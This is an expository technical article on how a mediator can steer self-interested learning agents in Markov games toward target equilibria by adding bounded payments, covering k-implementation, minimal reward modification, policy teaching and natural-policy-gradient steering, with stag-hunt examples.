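# Steering learning agents in Markov games with added rewards: what is proved about reach and cost

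## Learning agents, an outside payer, and what has to be bounded

Steering, in game theory and reinforcement learning, is the problem of guiding several self-interested learning agents towards a chosen behaviour by paying them. The agents play the same game many times and adjust to what they earn. An outside party, the mediator, can only observe them and add to their earnings; it cannot change the rules or give orders. *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty* (Huang, Thoma and colleagues, 2024) gives technology adoption as an example. People keep buying a cheap, inferior product, and the superior one stays expensive because few buy it. The mediator's task is to get the whole population to switch to the superior product.

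The idea of an outsider who can influence agents only by credibly promising them money goes back at least to *K-Implementation* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2011; first published in 2003), in which the agents reason about a game rather than learn it. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2026; first version 2023) introduced the name "steering problem" for the case where agents learn over many rounds.

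### Markov games and equilibria

In a Markov game, several agents act in a shared state that changes with their actions. The finite-horizon version has $N$ agents, $H$ steps and a fixed starting state $s_1$. At step $h$, every agent sees the state $s_h$ and picks an action, and these choices form the joint action $a_h$. Agent $n$ receives the reward $r^n_h(s_h,a_h)$, and the next state is drawn from a distribution that depends on $s_h$ and $a_h$. A policy $\pi^n$ gives agent $n$'s probability of each action in each state at each step. A policy profile $\pi=(\pi^1,\dots,\pi^N)$ lists one policy for each agent.

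The value of a state to agent $n$ is what the agent can expect to collect from there to the end if everyone follows the profile:

$$V^{n,\pi}_h(s)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{k=h}^{H} r^n_k(s_k,a_k)\ \Big|\ s_h=s\Big].$$

Write $J^n(\pi)=V^{n,\pi}_1(s_1)$ for the value of the whole game. Now let agent $n$ take a particular action $a$ at step $h$ and return to its policy afterwards, and call the expected total $Q^{n,\pi}_h(s,a)$. The advantage of the action is the difference

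$$A^{n,\pi}_h(s,a)=Q^{n,\pi}_h(s,a)-V^{n,\pi}_h(s).$$

A positive advantage means the action does better than the policy's average in that state. Many learning rules amount to shifting probability towards such actions.

A profile is a Nash equilibrium if no agent can gain by changing its policy alone:

$$J^n(\pi)\ \ge\ J^n(\tilde\pi^n,\pi^{-n})\quad\text{for every agent } n \text{ and every policy } \tilde\pi^n,$$

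where $\pi^{-n}$ stands for the policies of all the others. If those others never changed, agent $n$ would face an ordinary single-agent problem with a fixed best answer. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, points out that this condition fails in every run where the agents learn at the same time: each one's best answer moves while it is still looking for it.

### The stag hunt

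The smallest example of the trouble has one state, one step and two agents. Each either hunts (H), which pays well only in company, or gathers (G), which is safe. Huang and colleagues use these payoffs, with the row agent's listed first:

| | H | G |
|---|---|---|
| **H** | 5, 5 | 0, 4 |
| **G** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both (H, H) and (G, G) are equilibria, and both agents prefer the first. If the partner hunts with probability $p$, hunting earns $5p$ on average and gathering earns $4p+2(1-p)=2+2p$, so hunting is better only when $p>2/3$. *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization* (2021) gives the general form, in which joint hunting pays $a$, gathering beside a hunter $b$, joint gathering $d$ and hunting alone $c$, with $a>b\ge d>c$. The threshold is then $(d-c)/\big((a-b)+(d-c)\big)$, which is high when a lone hunter's loss, $d-c$, is large compared with what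 a lone gatherer forgoes, $a-b$.

Take two agents who each hunt half the time. Hunting is worth 2.5, gathering 3, and the policy's average is 2.75, so hunting has an advantage of −0.25 and gathering one of +0.25. Both agents hunt a little less. That makes hunting worse still for the other, and the pair slides to (G, G), where each earns 2 instead of 5. The same happens from any start with both agents below 2/3. (At exactly 2/3 each there is a third equilibrium, worth 10/3 to each agent, but the smallest joint push sends learners away from it.)

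When one agent starts above the threshold and the other below, the outcome depends on which agent moves faster. Replicator dynamics is a standard continuous-time model in which an action's probability grows in proportion to its advantage. Under this model and these payoffs, the curve $x+y=x^2+xy+y^2$ separates the starting points that lead both agents to hunt from those that don't, where $x$ and $y$ are the agents' starting probabilities of hunting. If one agent starts at 0.9, the other must start above roughly 0.35 for both to end up hunting. Panageas and Piliouras (2014), in *Average Case Performance of Replicator Dynamics in Potential Games*, computed that only 26.4% of all starting points in the stag hunt lead to this outcome.

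So most learners can still miss an equilibrium that everyone prefers. General convergence results do not help much here. Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026) observe in *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* that the known guarantees for policy-gradient learners are local. These guarantees cover agents that start near a stable equilibrium and leave open which equilibrium the others end up in.

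### The mediator

The agents play the $H$-step game once in each round $t=1,2,\dots,T$ and revise their policies between rounds. In round $t$, the mediator adds a steering reward $u^n_{t,h}(s,a)$ to agent $n$'s own reward, and the agents learn from the sum $r+u_t$. Every steering reward lies between zero and a payment cap $U_{\max}$. The mediator's steering strategy is its rule for choosing $u_t$ based on everything it has seen so far.

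In the stag hunt, a flat bonus of $b$ for hunting lowers the threshold from $2/3$ to $(2-b)/3$. With $b=1$, agents who each hunt half the time gain by hunting more, so they do. If $b$ is above 2, hunting is better whatever the partner does. Once both agents hunt more than two thirds of the time, the mediator can stop paying, because the game's own rewards are enough to lead them to always hunt.

The lower limit of zero means that the mediator cannot fine anyone. *Steering No-Regret Agents in MFGs under Model Uncertainty* (Widmer, Huang and He, 2025) uses the economists' name for this condition, limited liability. It restricts behaviour less than it appears to, because many learning rules, including natural policy gradient, which is built on advantages, respond only to differences between rewards. For such agents, as Huang and colleagues remark, adding the same constant to every offer changes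 how much the mediator pays but not what the agents learn. A mediator who would like to fine gathering can therefore reward hunting instead and get the same learning, provided the cap leaves room, but the ban on fines means that this steering costs money.

Monderer and Tennenholtz stress that a promised payment costs nothing if the outcome it depends on never happens. Later work likewise counts only the payments agents collect toward the steering cost.

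### Two assumptions about the learners

What the mediator can achieve depends on how the agents respond, and the literature has mostly worked with two assumptions. Huang and colleagues study Markovian agents, whose next policy profile depends only on the present one and on the present modified rewards:

$$\pi_{t+1}\sim f(\,\cdot\mid \pi_t,\ r+u_t).$$

The learning rule $f$ may be random or deterministic, and the agents may update separately or together. Their updates can depend on the current profile $\pi_t$ and the payments, but not on how the agents reached that profile. An agent that keeps a running average of past rewards, or retaliates for past actions, therefore falls outside the definition unless its current policy already records that information. This restriction applies only to the agents, so the mediator may remember the full history.

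The other assumption is about performance. An agent's regret after $T$ rounds is the amount by which the best single policy, chosen with hindsight, would have beaten what the agent did:

$$\mathrm{Reg}^n(T)=\max_{\tilde\pi^n}\ \sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[J^n_{r+u_t}(\tilde\pi^n,\pi_t^{-n})-J^n_{r+u_t}(\pi_t)\Big].$$

The subscript $r+u_t$ means that payments count as earnings. Agents are no-regret if $\mathrm{Reg}^n(T)/T$ goes to zero or below as $T$ grows. Standard algorithms keep regret to the order of $\sqrt{T}$. Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025) recall in *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* that no algorithm can do better against arbitrary opponents. Zhang and colleagues use this definition of no-regret up to a scaling factor. Their mediator knows the bound on regret but nothing else about how the agents choose.

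Because the sum includes payments, an agent who keeps ignoring a good offer builds up regret, and this is the mediator's only way to influence the agent. The comparison also holds the other agents' past play fixed. Two agents who always gather therefore have no regret, since hunting against a partner who gathers would have earned 0 instead of 2. Without payments, then, the assumption does not favour the better equilibrium.

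It also doesn't constrain what an agent does in any individual round. If earnings are scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and regret is at most $2\sqrt{T}$, regret over 10,000 rounds can be as high as 200. An agent can therefore do anything in 200 of those rounds, including the last, if it has no regret in the other 9,800.

Huang and colleagues defend their own assumption partly on psychological grounds, arguing that people lean heavily on recent experience, while keeping regret low usually takes careful processing of the whole past. This contrast is real, but some learners satisfy both assumptions. In a one-shot game like the stag hunt, online gradient ascent (take a small step towards higher payoff, then correct the result back to valid probabilities) does so if the step size suits the number of rounds $T$. Its next policy depends only on the present profile and rewards, and its regret grows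 no faster than $\sqrt{T}$. The two assumptions are better read as different kinds of knowledge about the agents, since the first describes each update, good or bad, and the second only limits regret over the long run.

### Reach, cost and why payments need a limit

Whether the mediator can bring about a profile is a separate question from what it costs. In the profile (H, G), the row agent hunts alone. This is not an equilibrium, because the row agent would gain 2 by gathering and the column agent would gain 1 by hunting. If the mediator pays the row agent slightly more than 2 for hunting and the column agent slightly more than 1 for gathering, neither gains by switching. The same method works for any combination of actions in any game, if the mediator pays enough for each action. Monderer and Tennenholtz call this obvious, and Zhang and colleagues call steering with an unbounded budget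 trivial.

A claim about reach is therefore informative only if payments are limited. The payment cap limits payments in each round. A profile is reachable if some steering strategy can produce it, exactly or to within a stated tolerance, in a given number of rounds and under a given cap. Other limits apply to total payments over the whole run or to the average payment per round, and the choice between these two is tied to how success is measured.

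Huang and colleagues fix the number of rounds $T$ in advance and look at the policy profile that stands at the end. Let $g(\pi)$ be the mediator's goal, for instance the agents' total reward, or minus the distance to a target profile. The steering gap and the steering cost are

$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}\big[\max_{\pi} g(\pi)-g(\pi_{T+1})\big],\qquad C=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{n=1}^{N}J^n_{u_t}(\pi_t)\Big],$$

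where $J^n_{u_t}$ counts only the mediator's payments. If the goal in the stag hunt is total reward, whose maximum is 10, and steering leaves both agents hunting with probability 0.9, their expected total is 8.86 and the gap is 1.14. How the agents behaved along the way affects the cost but not the gap.

Zhang and colleagues score steering by averages over the rounds as the number of rounds grows without limit. They compare how often each outcome of the game occurs with how often it would occur under the target equilibrium. The sum of the absolute differences is the directness gap, which can be at most 2. If the target is (H, H), a pair that plays (H, H) in half the rounds and (G, G) in the other half has a directness gap of 1. Steering succeeds if the directness gap and the average payment per round both go to zero. Widmer and colleagues add up each round's shortfall from the best value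 of the goal and require the sum to grow more slowly than $T$, which is the same kind of standard. In *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games*, Yorulmaz and Başar (2026) also score their method by directness gap and average payment, and they distinguish their assumption of low regret from work that models specific learning dynamics.

A good result on one of these scales does not carry over to the other. A small directness gap leaves the final round unconstrained, as the allowance of 200 free rounds showed. A randomised target adds a further problem, because the agents' average play can match the target exactly even though no single round comes near it. In matching pennies, where one agent wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, the agents can cycle for ever through the four combinations of heads and tails, and their average play is then exactly the fifty-fifty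 equilibrium. Cai and colleagues note that many standard learning algorithms cycle, or even behave chaotically, in simple two-player games where one agent's gain is the other's loss, although their averages converge.

The step from the final policy to the average fails for a different reason, as (H, G) shows. A mediator with a fixed number of rounds may bring the agents close to (H, G) by the end, and its score is unaffected if they drift away once payments stop. Over an endless run, it would have to keep paying to hold them there. No-regret agents will not keep giving up 2 and 1 per round without compensation, so the average payment must total at least 3 per round and cannot vanish.

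The cost guarantees can't be derived from each other either. If payments total $2\sqrt{T}$, the average per round tends to zero, falling from 0.02 over 10,000 rounds to 0.002 over a million, but the total rises from 200 to 2,000 and grows without bound. Conversely, a total for one fixed $T$ doesn't show how spending would grow over a longer run.

Huang and colleagues say that their results and those of Zhang and colleagues are "not directly comparable". They cite differences in the agents, the scoring and the mediator's powers. When the target involves randomising, Zhang and colleagues let the mediator recommend actions to the agents as well as pay them, while in Huang and colleagues' setting the mediator can only pay them.

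## Changing the rewards once so that the target becomes an equilibrium

The simplest version of the mediator's problem leaves out learning. The mediator changes the rewards once, and the agents then play an equilibrium of the changed game, however they find it. The problem is to determine which changes to the reward tables make the target an equilibrium, or the only equilibrium, and how small those changes can be.

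### Promises that cost nothing at the target

Monderer and Tennenholtz assume only that agents avoid dominated actions, an even weaker assumption than equilibrium play. One action weakly dominates another if it does at least as well whatever the other agents do, and strictly better in at least one case. The mediator announces non-negative payments that depend on the joint action. The agents must believe the announcement, and the mediator must be able to observe their actions. The announcement is a $k$-implementation of a target if the target is the only outcome left once the agents discard dominated actions, and the mediator pays at most $k$ at that outcome.

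Let $z=(z^1,\dots,z^N)$ be a pure target in a one-step game, with one action for each agent. Paying agent $n$ for any action other than $z^n$ only makes $z^n$ less attractive, so the mediator sets those payments to zero. For each combination $a^{-n}$ of the others' actions, the payment for $z^n$ then has to cover what the agent gives up by not choosing its best reply:

$$u^n(z^n,a^{-n})=\max_{a^n}\big[r^n(a^n,a^{-n})-r^n(z^n,a^{-n})\big]+\delta^n(a^{-n}).$$

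The maximum includes $a^n=z^n$, so it is never negative. The extra term $\delta^n$ is zero when the others play their part of the target. In at least one other case it is positive, though as small as the mediator likes, and this supplies the strict inequality that dominance requires. At the target itself the mediator pays

$$k(z)=\sum_{n=1}^{N}\max_{a^n}\big[r^n(a^n,z^{-n})-r^n(z)\big],$$

and no implementation is cheaper. Each term is what one agent would gain by deviating alone. All the terms are zero exactly when $z$ is a Nash equilibrium, so the pure profiles that a mediator can implement for free are the pure equilibria.

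Take (H, H) in the stag hunt. Beside a hunter, hunting already pays best and needs no payment. A lone hunter earns 0 where gathering would have earned 2, so the mediator promises $2+\delta$ to anyone who hunts alone:

| | H | G |
|---|---|---|
| **H** | 5, 5 | 2+δ, 4 |
| **G** | 4, 2+δ | 2, 2 |

Hunting is now better whatever the partner does, so both agents hunt. The mediator pays nothing because nobody hunts alone. The flat bonus of more than 2 also leads both agents to hunt, but the mediator would owe it to both of them in every round. For (H, G), the formula gives the same total of 3 as before.

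The payment cap matters even when the price is zero. With a cap below 2, the mediator cannot make hunting dominant, even though it would never have had to pay. How much a mediator must promise depends on the payoffs at outcomes other than the target. In Monderer and Tennenholtz's example, two agents choose between a fast and a slow service provider. An agent earns 6 alone on the fast provider and 4 alone on the slow one, and each earns half as much if they share. To get agent 1 onto the fast provider and agent 2 onto the slow one, the mediator promises 10 to agent 1 if both choose fast and 10 to agent 2 if both choose slow. By the formula, promises of 1 and 4 would be enough.

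Mixed equilibria also have a price of zero. If the mediator can see the agents' action probabilities, like a system administrator who inspects the programs that users submit, it only has to promise payments. If it sees only their actions, Monderer and Tennenholtz show that it can still implement any mixed equilibrium at zero price, but it also needs a correlation device to send the agents signals about what to play.

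Computing the payments is easy for a single target. It is hard when the mediator would accept any profile in a given set, because the mediator must then decide which acceptable action should dominate each unwanted one. Chen, Haydn and colleagues (2022), in *Game Implementation*, proved that this version is NP-hard even with two agents and a budget of zero. They also state that the hardness proof in the original paper was wrong.

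### Making the target the only equilibrium

If the agents play an equilibrium, the mediator does not need to make the target action dominant for every agent. Suppose it promises only the row agent $2+\delta$ for hunting alone. Hunting is then dominant for the row agent, and the column agent's best response is to hunt too, so (H, H) is the only equilibrium. The mediator changes one entry of the table instead of two, but the column agent must foresee, or notice, that the row agent will hunt.

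Wu, McMahan and colleagues (2024), in *Minimally Modifying a Markov Game to Achieve Any Nash Equilibrium and Value*, solve this problem for Markov games with two agents whose rewards always sum to zero. Start with one step. Let $R$ be the table of the row agent's rewards, let $p$ and $q$ be the two agents' target probabilities, and let $I$ and $J$ be the sets of actions that $p$ and $q$ actually use. The pair $(p,q)$ is the only equilibrium exactly when two conditions hold. Against the other agent's target mix, every action an agent uses must earn it the same, and every unused action must earn strictly less. In addition, the matrix

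$$\begin{pmatrix}R_{IJ}&-\mathbf 1\\ \mathbf 1^{\top}&0\end{pmatrix}$$

must be invertible, where $R_{IJ}$ is the part of the table that the agents use.

The second condition, that the matrix is invertible, rules out targets where an agent can adjust its mix without breaking the equilibrium. If the matrix is not invertible because the column agent can do this, there is a direction $d\neq 0$, with entries summing to zero, for which $R_{IJ}\,d=0$. The column agent can shift its probabilities slightly along $d$ without changing what any of the row agent's used actions earns, and the shifted profile is a second equilibrium. Since only a square matrix can be invertible, both agents must use the same number of actions. A target in which the row agent always plays one action while the column agent mixes two can therefore never be the only equilibrium, because the column agent is indifferent between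 its two actions and any nearby mix earns it the same reward.

In a Markov game, each state at each step has a table of its own, made up of the immediate reward plus the expected value of what follows. The aim is to make the target the only Markov perfect equilibrium, which means that it is an equilibrium from every state at every step, including states that play never reaches. If rewards must lie between $-b$ and $b$, and the mediator also wants the game's value to the row agent to fall in a chosen range, Wu and colleagues' theorem gives two conditions that are together necessary and sufficient:

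- in every state at every step, the two agents use equally many actions;
- the chosen range overlaps the open interval $(-Hb,\,Hb)$.

The condition does not involve the transition probabilities. To prove sufficiency, Wu and colleagues build a generalised rock-paper-scissors game that has any given $(p,q)$ with equal supports as its only equilibrium, with value zero. They put a scaled copy into every state and add the same constant everywhere. All states at a given step then have the same value, so it no longer matters which state an action leads to.

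Finding the smallest change, rather than just some change, is an optimisation problem:

$$\min_{R}\ \ell(R,R^\circ)\quad\text{such that } (p,q) \text{ is the only equilibrium, the value is in range, and all } |R|\le b,$$

where $R^\circ$ is the original table and $\ell$ measures the distance between the two. Invertibility is the awkward constraint, because it makes the problem non-convex. Wu and colleagues' algorithm drops it, replaces each strict inequality by a margin $\iota$, keeps rewards a distance $\lambda$ inside their bounds, and solves the convex program that is left. It then adds a random multiple, between $-\lambda$ and $\lambda$, of the rock-paper-scissors table to each state, which restores invertibility with probability one. For a cost such as the sum of absolute changes, the result exceeds the true minimum by at most a constant times $\max(\iota,\lambda)$. The theorem lets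 $\iota$ and $\lambda$ vary independently, but where the target leaves actions unused, the random term has to stay below $\iota$. A negative draw makes those actions slightly better, and a large one would make them worth playing.

Wu and colleagues use the method to make an unfair game fair. In a simplified version of two-finger Morra, a guessing game, the row agent loses 1/12 per round on average. Raising three of the four payoff entries, by 0.04, 0.14 and 0.14, brings the game's value to zero without changing the equilibrium. The algorithm took about ten seconds on a laptop to handle one-step games with 512 actions per agent.

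The 0.32 by which the Morra table moves measures the effort of rewriting the table, including entries that nobody will play, rather than money paid. Wu and colleagues also consider a "forever cost", which weights each change by how often equilibrium play reaches it. In Morra this is 1/12 in every round, indefinitely. Since the game is zero-sum, the column agent pays this money, which a mediator limited to non-negative payments could not arrange. The forever cost can also be zero, as it is for the insurance promise in the stag hunt, even though that promise moves the table by $4+2\delta$.

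### General-sum games

The stag hunt is not zero-sum, so Wu and colleagues' theorem does not cover it. McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimally Installing Strict Equilibria*, drop the zero-sum restriction and allow any number of agents. They aim for strict equilibria, in which any agent that deviates alone does worse. A strict Nash equilibrium has to be pure, because an agent who randomises is indifferent between the actions it mixes. Some randomised behaviour becomes possible if the mediator can recommend actions to the agents. They characterise exactly what is possible in one-step games, give sufficient conditions for Markov games, and provide linear programs that find the lowest-cost rewards.

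But a game can have more than one strict equilibrium. Both (H, H) and (G, G) are strict equilibria of the original stag hunt, so by this standard the mediator does not need to change the rewards. McMahan and colleagues' argument that strictness makes behaviour predictable assumes that the mediator publicly recommends the target and that each agent expects the others to follow, but two learners who start out mostly gathering have no such expectation.

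Han, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Game Changer Problem*, do require uniqueness, for pure targets, and limit the mediator to a fixed list of reward values such as grades or whole-number wages. Two values are enough in a general-sum one-step game, because the target becomes strictly dominant if each agent gets the higher value when it plays its part of the target and the lower value otherwise. Zero-sum games need three, because the target entry must be larger than everything else in its column and smaller than everything else in its row. A finite list also removes the need for margins, since moving to the next value on the list is enough to make an inequality strict, so their algorithms for one-step games find the exact minimum cost. Their extension to Markov games covers only the zero-sum case. Neither paper establishes which randomised profiles can be the only Nash equilibrium of a general-sum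 Markov game.

### Teaching a policy to a single agent

Haoqi Zhang and David Parkes introduced the one-agent version of this problem earlier, in 2008, as policy teaching. An interested party adds limited incentives to a Markov decision process, which is a Markov game with one agent, so that an agent who plans optimally chooses a desired policy.

Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, bound how much the rewards have to change. Their agent maximises its long-run average reward $\rho$, and the target policy $\pi_\dagger$ must beat every other deterministic policy by a margin $\epsilon$. With 10 states and 2 actions there are 1,023 rivals, but Rakhsha and colleagues show that it is enough to beat the 10 that differ from the target in a single state. Write $\pi_\dagger\{s;a\}$ for the policy that follows the target except for taking action $a$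 in state $s$, and $\mu(s)$ for the share of time that this policy spends in $s$. Cutting the reward for $a$ in $s$ by $x$ lowers the rival's average by $\mu(s)\,x$, so the necessary cut is

$$\chi(s,a)=\max\Big\{0,\ \frac{\rho(\pi_\dagger\{s;a\})-\rho(\pi_\dagger)+\epsilon}{\mu(s)}\Big\}.$$

The smallest change that installs the target then satisfies

$$\frac{\alpha}{2}\,\|\chi\|_\infty\ \le\ \|\hat R-R\|_p\ \le\ \|\chi\|_p .$$

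Here $\hat R$ is the new reward table, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, measures how much the next-state distributions of different states and actions overlap. Cutting the rewards by exactly $\chi$ achieves the upper bound.

A problem with one state, where $\alpha=1$, illustrates both ends of the range. Two actions earn 1 and 0, the target is the worse one, and $\epsilon=0.1$, so $\chi=1.1$. The mediator can lower the better action's reward by 1.1, or lower it by 0.55 and raise the target's reward by 0.55. The largest single change is half as large under the second option, which meets the lower bound. But the agent will then play the target and collect the extra 0.55 in every round, whereas the first option changes only a reward that the agent stops collecting.

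Rakhsha and colleagues prove that this advantage carries over to learning agents. If the attack leaves the target's rewards unchanged, the share of rounds in which a no-regret learner departs from the target and the average cost both tend to zero. In their simulations of a standard no-regret algorithm on a four-state problem, the total cost of the attack that also changed the target's rewards grew in proportion to time.

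A mediator who can only make payments does not have this option. With one agent, the cost in Monderer and Tennenholtz's model is what the agent would gain by abandoning the target, which is zero only if the target was already optimal. Implementation is free in the stag hunt because the mediator promises to pay an agent only if its partner takes an action that the partner does not end up taking.

### Shaping that leaves the equilibria alone

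Some added rewards change no equilibrium at all. Potential-based shaping gives agent $n$, on each move from state $s$ to state $s'$, the extra reward

$$F^n(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi^n(s')-\Phi^n(s),$$

where $\Phi^n$ is any function of the state that is zero at the end of the game, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor (1 in the finite-horizon games here). Ng, Harada and Russell proposed it in 1999 to speed up single learners. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, proved that it leaves the set of Nash equilibria of any general-sum Markov game unchanged. Along any path the added terms cancel except for the first, so the value of every joint action in state $s$ falls by the same $\Phi^n(s)$ and no comparison between actions changes. Lu and colleagues also proved a converse: for any function of $s$ and $s'$ that lacks this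 form, some game exists in which adding it changes the equilibria.

Shaping can still affect which equilibrium learners reach. Wiewiora showed in 2003 that for Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a running estimate of each action's value, shaping has the same effect as starting from different estimates. In a stag hunt where the agents first walk to the forest or the field, a high potential on the forest makes both agents overrate it at first. They go there more often and may pass the hunting threshold before experience corrects their estimates.

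This depends on the estimates being wrong. An agent that updates from exact advantages, as natural policy gradient does in theory, does not respond to shaping, because shaping lowers $Q$ and $V$ by the same amount. In the one-step stag hunt, shaping only adds a constant. Where shaping does have an effect, the theory does not predict its direction. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the invariance theorem constrains the optimal policies but not the learner's path in finite time, and *SAT-MARL* (2020) notes that shaping several agents can help or hurt their performance.

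### When the agents have to find the equilibrium

Wu and colleagues want a unique equilibrium so that agents will find it whatever method they use to solve the game. This reasoning holds for agents who compute an equilibrium, but for agents who learn, Wu and colleagues rely only on average play approaching it. For example, if the target is for two agents to play each of their two actions half the time, the rock-paper-scissors construction is exactly matching pennies, in which many learners cycle around the equilibrium forever.

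Dominance prevents cycling in the stag hunt, but the agents can still learn slowly. With the promise of $2+\delta$ and a partner who hunts with probability $p$, hunting is better than gathering by $p+\delta(1-p)$, which is close to $\delta$ when hunting is rare. If both agents start at $p=0.01$ and follow replicator dynamics with $\delta=0.01$, they need about 77 units of time to reach $p=0.99$, and after 50 units they still hunt only 4% of the time. With $\delta=1$, they need about 9 units.

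The mediator also pays while the agents are still moving toward the target, because they sometimes hunt alone. Counting one play per unit of time, the expected payments total about 15.9 with $\delta=0.01$ and about 5.9 with $\delta=1$, so the larger promise costs the mediator less. Both promises have price zero as $k$-implementations.

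## Agents whose learning rule is known

The promises in the previous section stayed fixed while the agents learned. A mediator who knows the learning rule can predict the next policy profile from the current one, so it can change the payments every round to produce the step it wants. Huang and colleagues prove that such a mediator can steer agents who follow natural policy gradient, a standard learning rule. If every action has some probability at the start and the payment cap is high enough, the mediator can bring the value of its goal at the final policy profile to within any tolerance of the best value. The target need not be an equilibrium, and the game can have any number of agents, states and steps.

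The proof gives an explicit formula for the payments, which keeps each payment below a known limit but is not designed to keep the total low. In the stag hunt, a mediator can reach the same target with about half the total payment.

### The learning rule

Under natural policy gradient, an agent multiplies the probability of each action by an exponential of its advantage:

$$\pi^n_{t+1,h}(a\mid s)\ \propto\ \pi^n_{t,h}(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\big(\alpha\,A^{n,\pi_t}_{h,\,r+u_t}(s,a)\big).$$

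The learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of the step, and the subscript $r+u_t$ means payments count towards the advantage. The sign $\propto$ means the agent rescales the results to sum to one. When $\alpha$ is small, the rule behaves much like the replicator dynamics of the earlier sections.

With two actions the rule becomes simpler if we track the log-odds of hunting, $\ell=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. Let $q$ be the partner's probability of hunting and $b$ the mediator's payment for hunting. Hunting is then worth $3q-2+b$ more than gathering, and

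$$\ell_{t+1}=\ell_t+\alpha\,(3q_t-2+b_t).$$

If both agents hunt half the time, $\alpha=0.01$ and no reward is added, each agent's log-odds of hunting fall from 0 to −0.005, so its probability of hunting falls from 0.5 to about 0.4988.

Natural policy gradient belongs to a family called policy mirror descent. An agent in this family keeps a score $\theta(s,a)$ for each action and adds $\alpha$ times the advantage to it every round. It then plays the probabilities $z$ that maximise

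$$\sum_a \theta(s,a)\,z(a)-\phi(z),$$

where $\phi$ is a convex function that determines how scores turn into probabilities. Choosing $\phi(z)=\sum_a z(a)\ln z(a)$ gives natural policy gradient, and the scores are then log-probabilities. Choosing $\phi(z)=\tfrac12\sum_a z(a)^2$ gives online gradient ascent, which the first section described.

The proof relies on the fact that, for the whole family, adding the same number to every score in a state does not change the policy. The probabilities sum to one, so every candidate $z$ gains the same amount. The mediator therefore only has to get the differences between the actions' scores right.

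### Building the payments

Let $\pi_1$ be the starting profile and $\tilde\pi$ the target, both with positive probability on every action. To move from one to the other, an agent has to change the log-probability of each action by $\ln\tilde\pi(a|s)-\ln\pi_1(a|s)$. The mediator spreads this change evenly over $T$ rounds. Since each round multiplies the advantage by $\alpha$, the push needed per round is

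$$\nu^n_h(s,a)=\frac{1}{\alpha T}\,\ln\frac{\tilde\pi^n_h(a\mid s)}{\pi^n_{1,h}(a\mid s)}.$$

If the agent's advantages equalled $\nu$ in every round, up to a constant in each state, the changes would add up and the agent would play exactly $\tilde\pi$ after $T$ rounds.

But the agent also has preferences of its own, which come from the game's rewards. The mediator knows the game and sees the current profile, so it can calculate these advantages and subtract them. It also subtracts the average of $\nu$ under the agent's current policy:

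$$x^n_{t,h}(s,a)=\nu^n_h(s,a)-A^{n,\pi_t}_{h,\,r}(s,a)-\mathbb E_{a'\sim\pi^n_{t,h}(\cdot|s)}\big[\nu^n_h(s,a')\big].$$

If the mediator could pay $x$, the game's own advantages would cancel and only the push would remain. It can't, because $x$ averages zero in every state and so has negative entries wherever it has positive ones. The mediator therefore raises all the payments at step $h$ by the same amount, just enough to bring the lowest one up to zero:

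$$u^n_{t,h}(s,a)=x^n_{t,h}(s,a)-\min_{s',a'}x^n_{t,h}(s',a').$$

The minimum is taken over all states as well as all actions. Raising each state's payments only as far as that state requires would be cheaper, but the expected payment would then differ between states, and agents who care about future rewards could learn to seek the states that pay more. Suppose the second step of a game takes place either in a forest, where the agents play the stag hunt, or in an idle state, where their actions make no difference. The agents hunt with probability 0.2 and the mediator promises 2.60 for hunting, so the expected payment in the forest is 0.52. If the idle state paid nothing, the agents would learn at the first step to head for the forest just to collect the money. The formula prevents this by paying 0.52 in the idle state too, whatever the agent does there.

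If the expected payment is the same in every state, future payments add the same constant to the value of every action at the earlier step, which does not affect learning. But the expected payment in every state must then be as large as in the state that needs the most, even if play never reaches that state.

Equal payments shorten the proof, but steering does not require them. The mediator also knows the transition probabilities, so it could vary payments between states, working backwards from the last step and adjusting earlier payments to offset any distortion from later ones. In the forest example, it could pay nothing in the idle state if the agents could not influence which state they enter.

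The mediator needs money to cancel the agents' own preferences. Zhang, Du and Dong (2026), in *A Controllability Perspective on Steering Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Learners in Games*, study steering without payments. In their one-step game, a single player steers a learner only by changing its own mixed strategy over time. The learner follows a continuous-time rule from a class that includes replicator dynamics. They prove that the player can steer the learner between any two fully mixed policies exactly when two conditions hold. The player must have a fully mixed strategy that makes the learner indifferent between all of the learner's actions, and small changes to that strategy must be able to shift the learner's relative payoffs in every direction.

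The stag hunt satisfies both conditions. A player who hunts two thirds of the time leaves its partner indifferent. Hunting slightly more often than that shifts the partner toward hunting, and hunting slightly less often shifts it away. In the prisoner's dilemma, each agent can give up $c$ to give the other a larger benefit $b$. Refusing always earns $c$ more, so no strategy makes a partner indifferent, and none can teach it to cooperate. A mediator with a high enough cap can create this indifference in any game.

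### How high the cap must be

With rewards between 0 and 1, no advantage is larger than $H$ in absolute value, since the game has only $H$ steps. Each $x$ therefore lies within $H$, plus the size of the push, of zero. Raising the payments to be non-negative can at most double this range, so a sufficient cap is

$$U_{\max}=2H+\frac{2}{\alpha T}\,D.$$

Here $D$ is the largest difference, over all agents, states and actions, between the needed change in an action's log-probability and the average needed change under the agent's current policy. The term $2H$ is what it takes to overcome the game's own incentives, and more rounds do not reduce it. The other term is what it takes to change the agents' policies, and it shrinks as the number of rounds or the learning rate grows. If the cap is high enough, even one round is enough.

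The mediator may need a much smaller cap than this bound gives. Suppose two stag-hunt players both start with a 0.2 probability of hunting and have to reach 0.99 in 500 rounds, with $\alpha=0.01$. Payoffs here go up to 5 instead of 1, so the $2H$ term becomes 10, and the movement term adds about 2.4, for a total of about 12.4. A direct calculation from the update rule shows that a cap of about 1.61 is enough. A cap below 1.4 fails regardless of the number of rounds, because hunting is worth 1.4 less than gathering at the start and both players become less likely to hunt.

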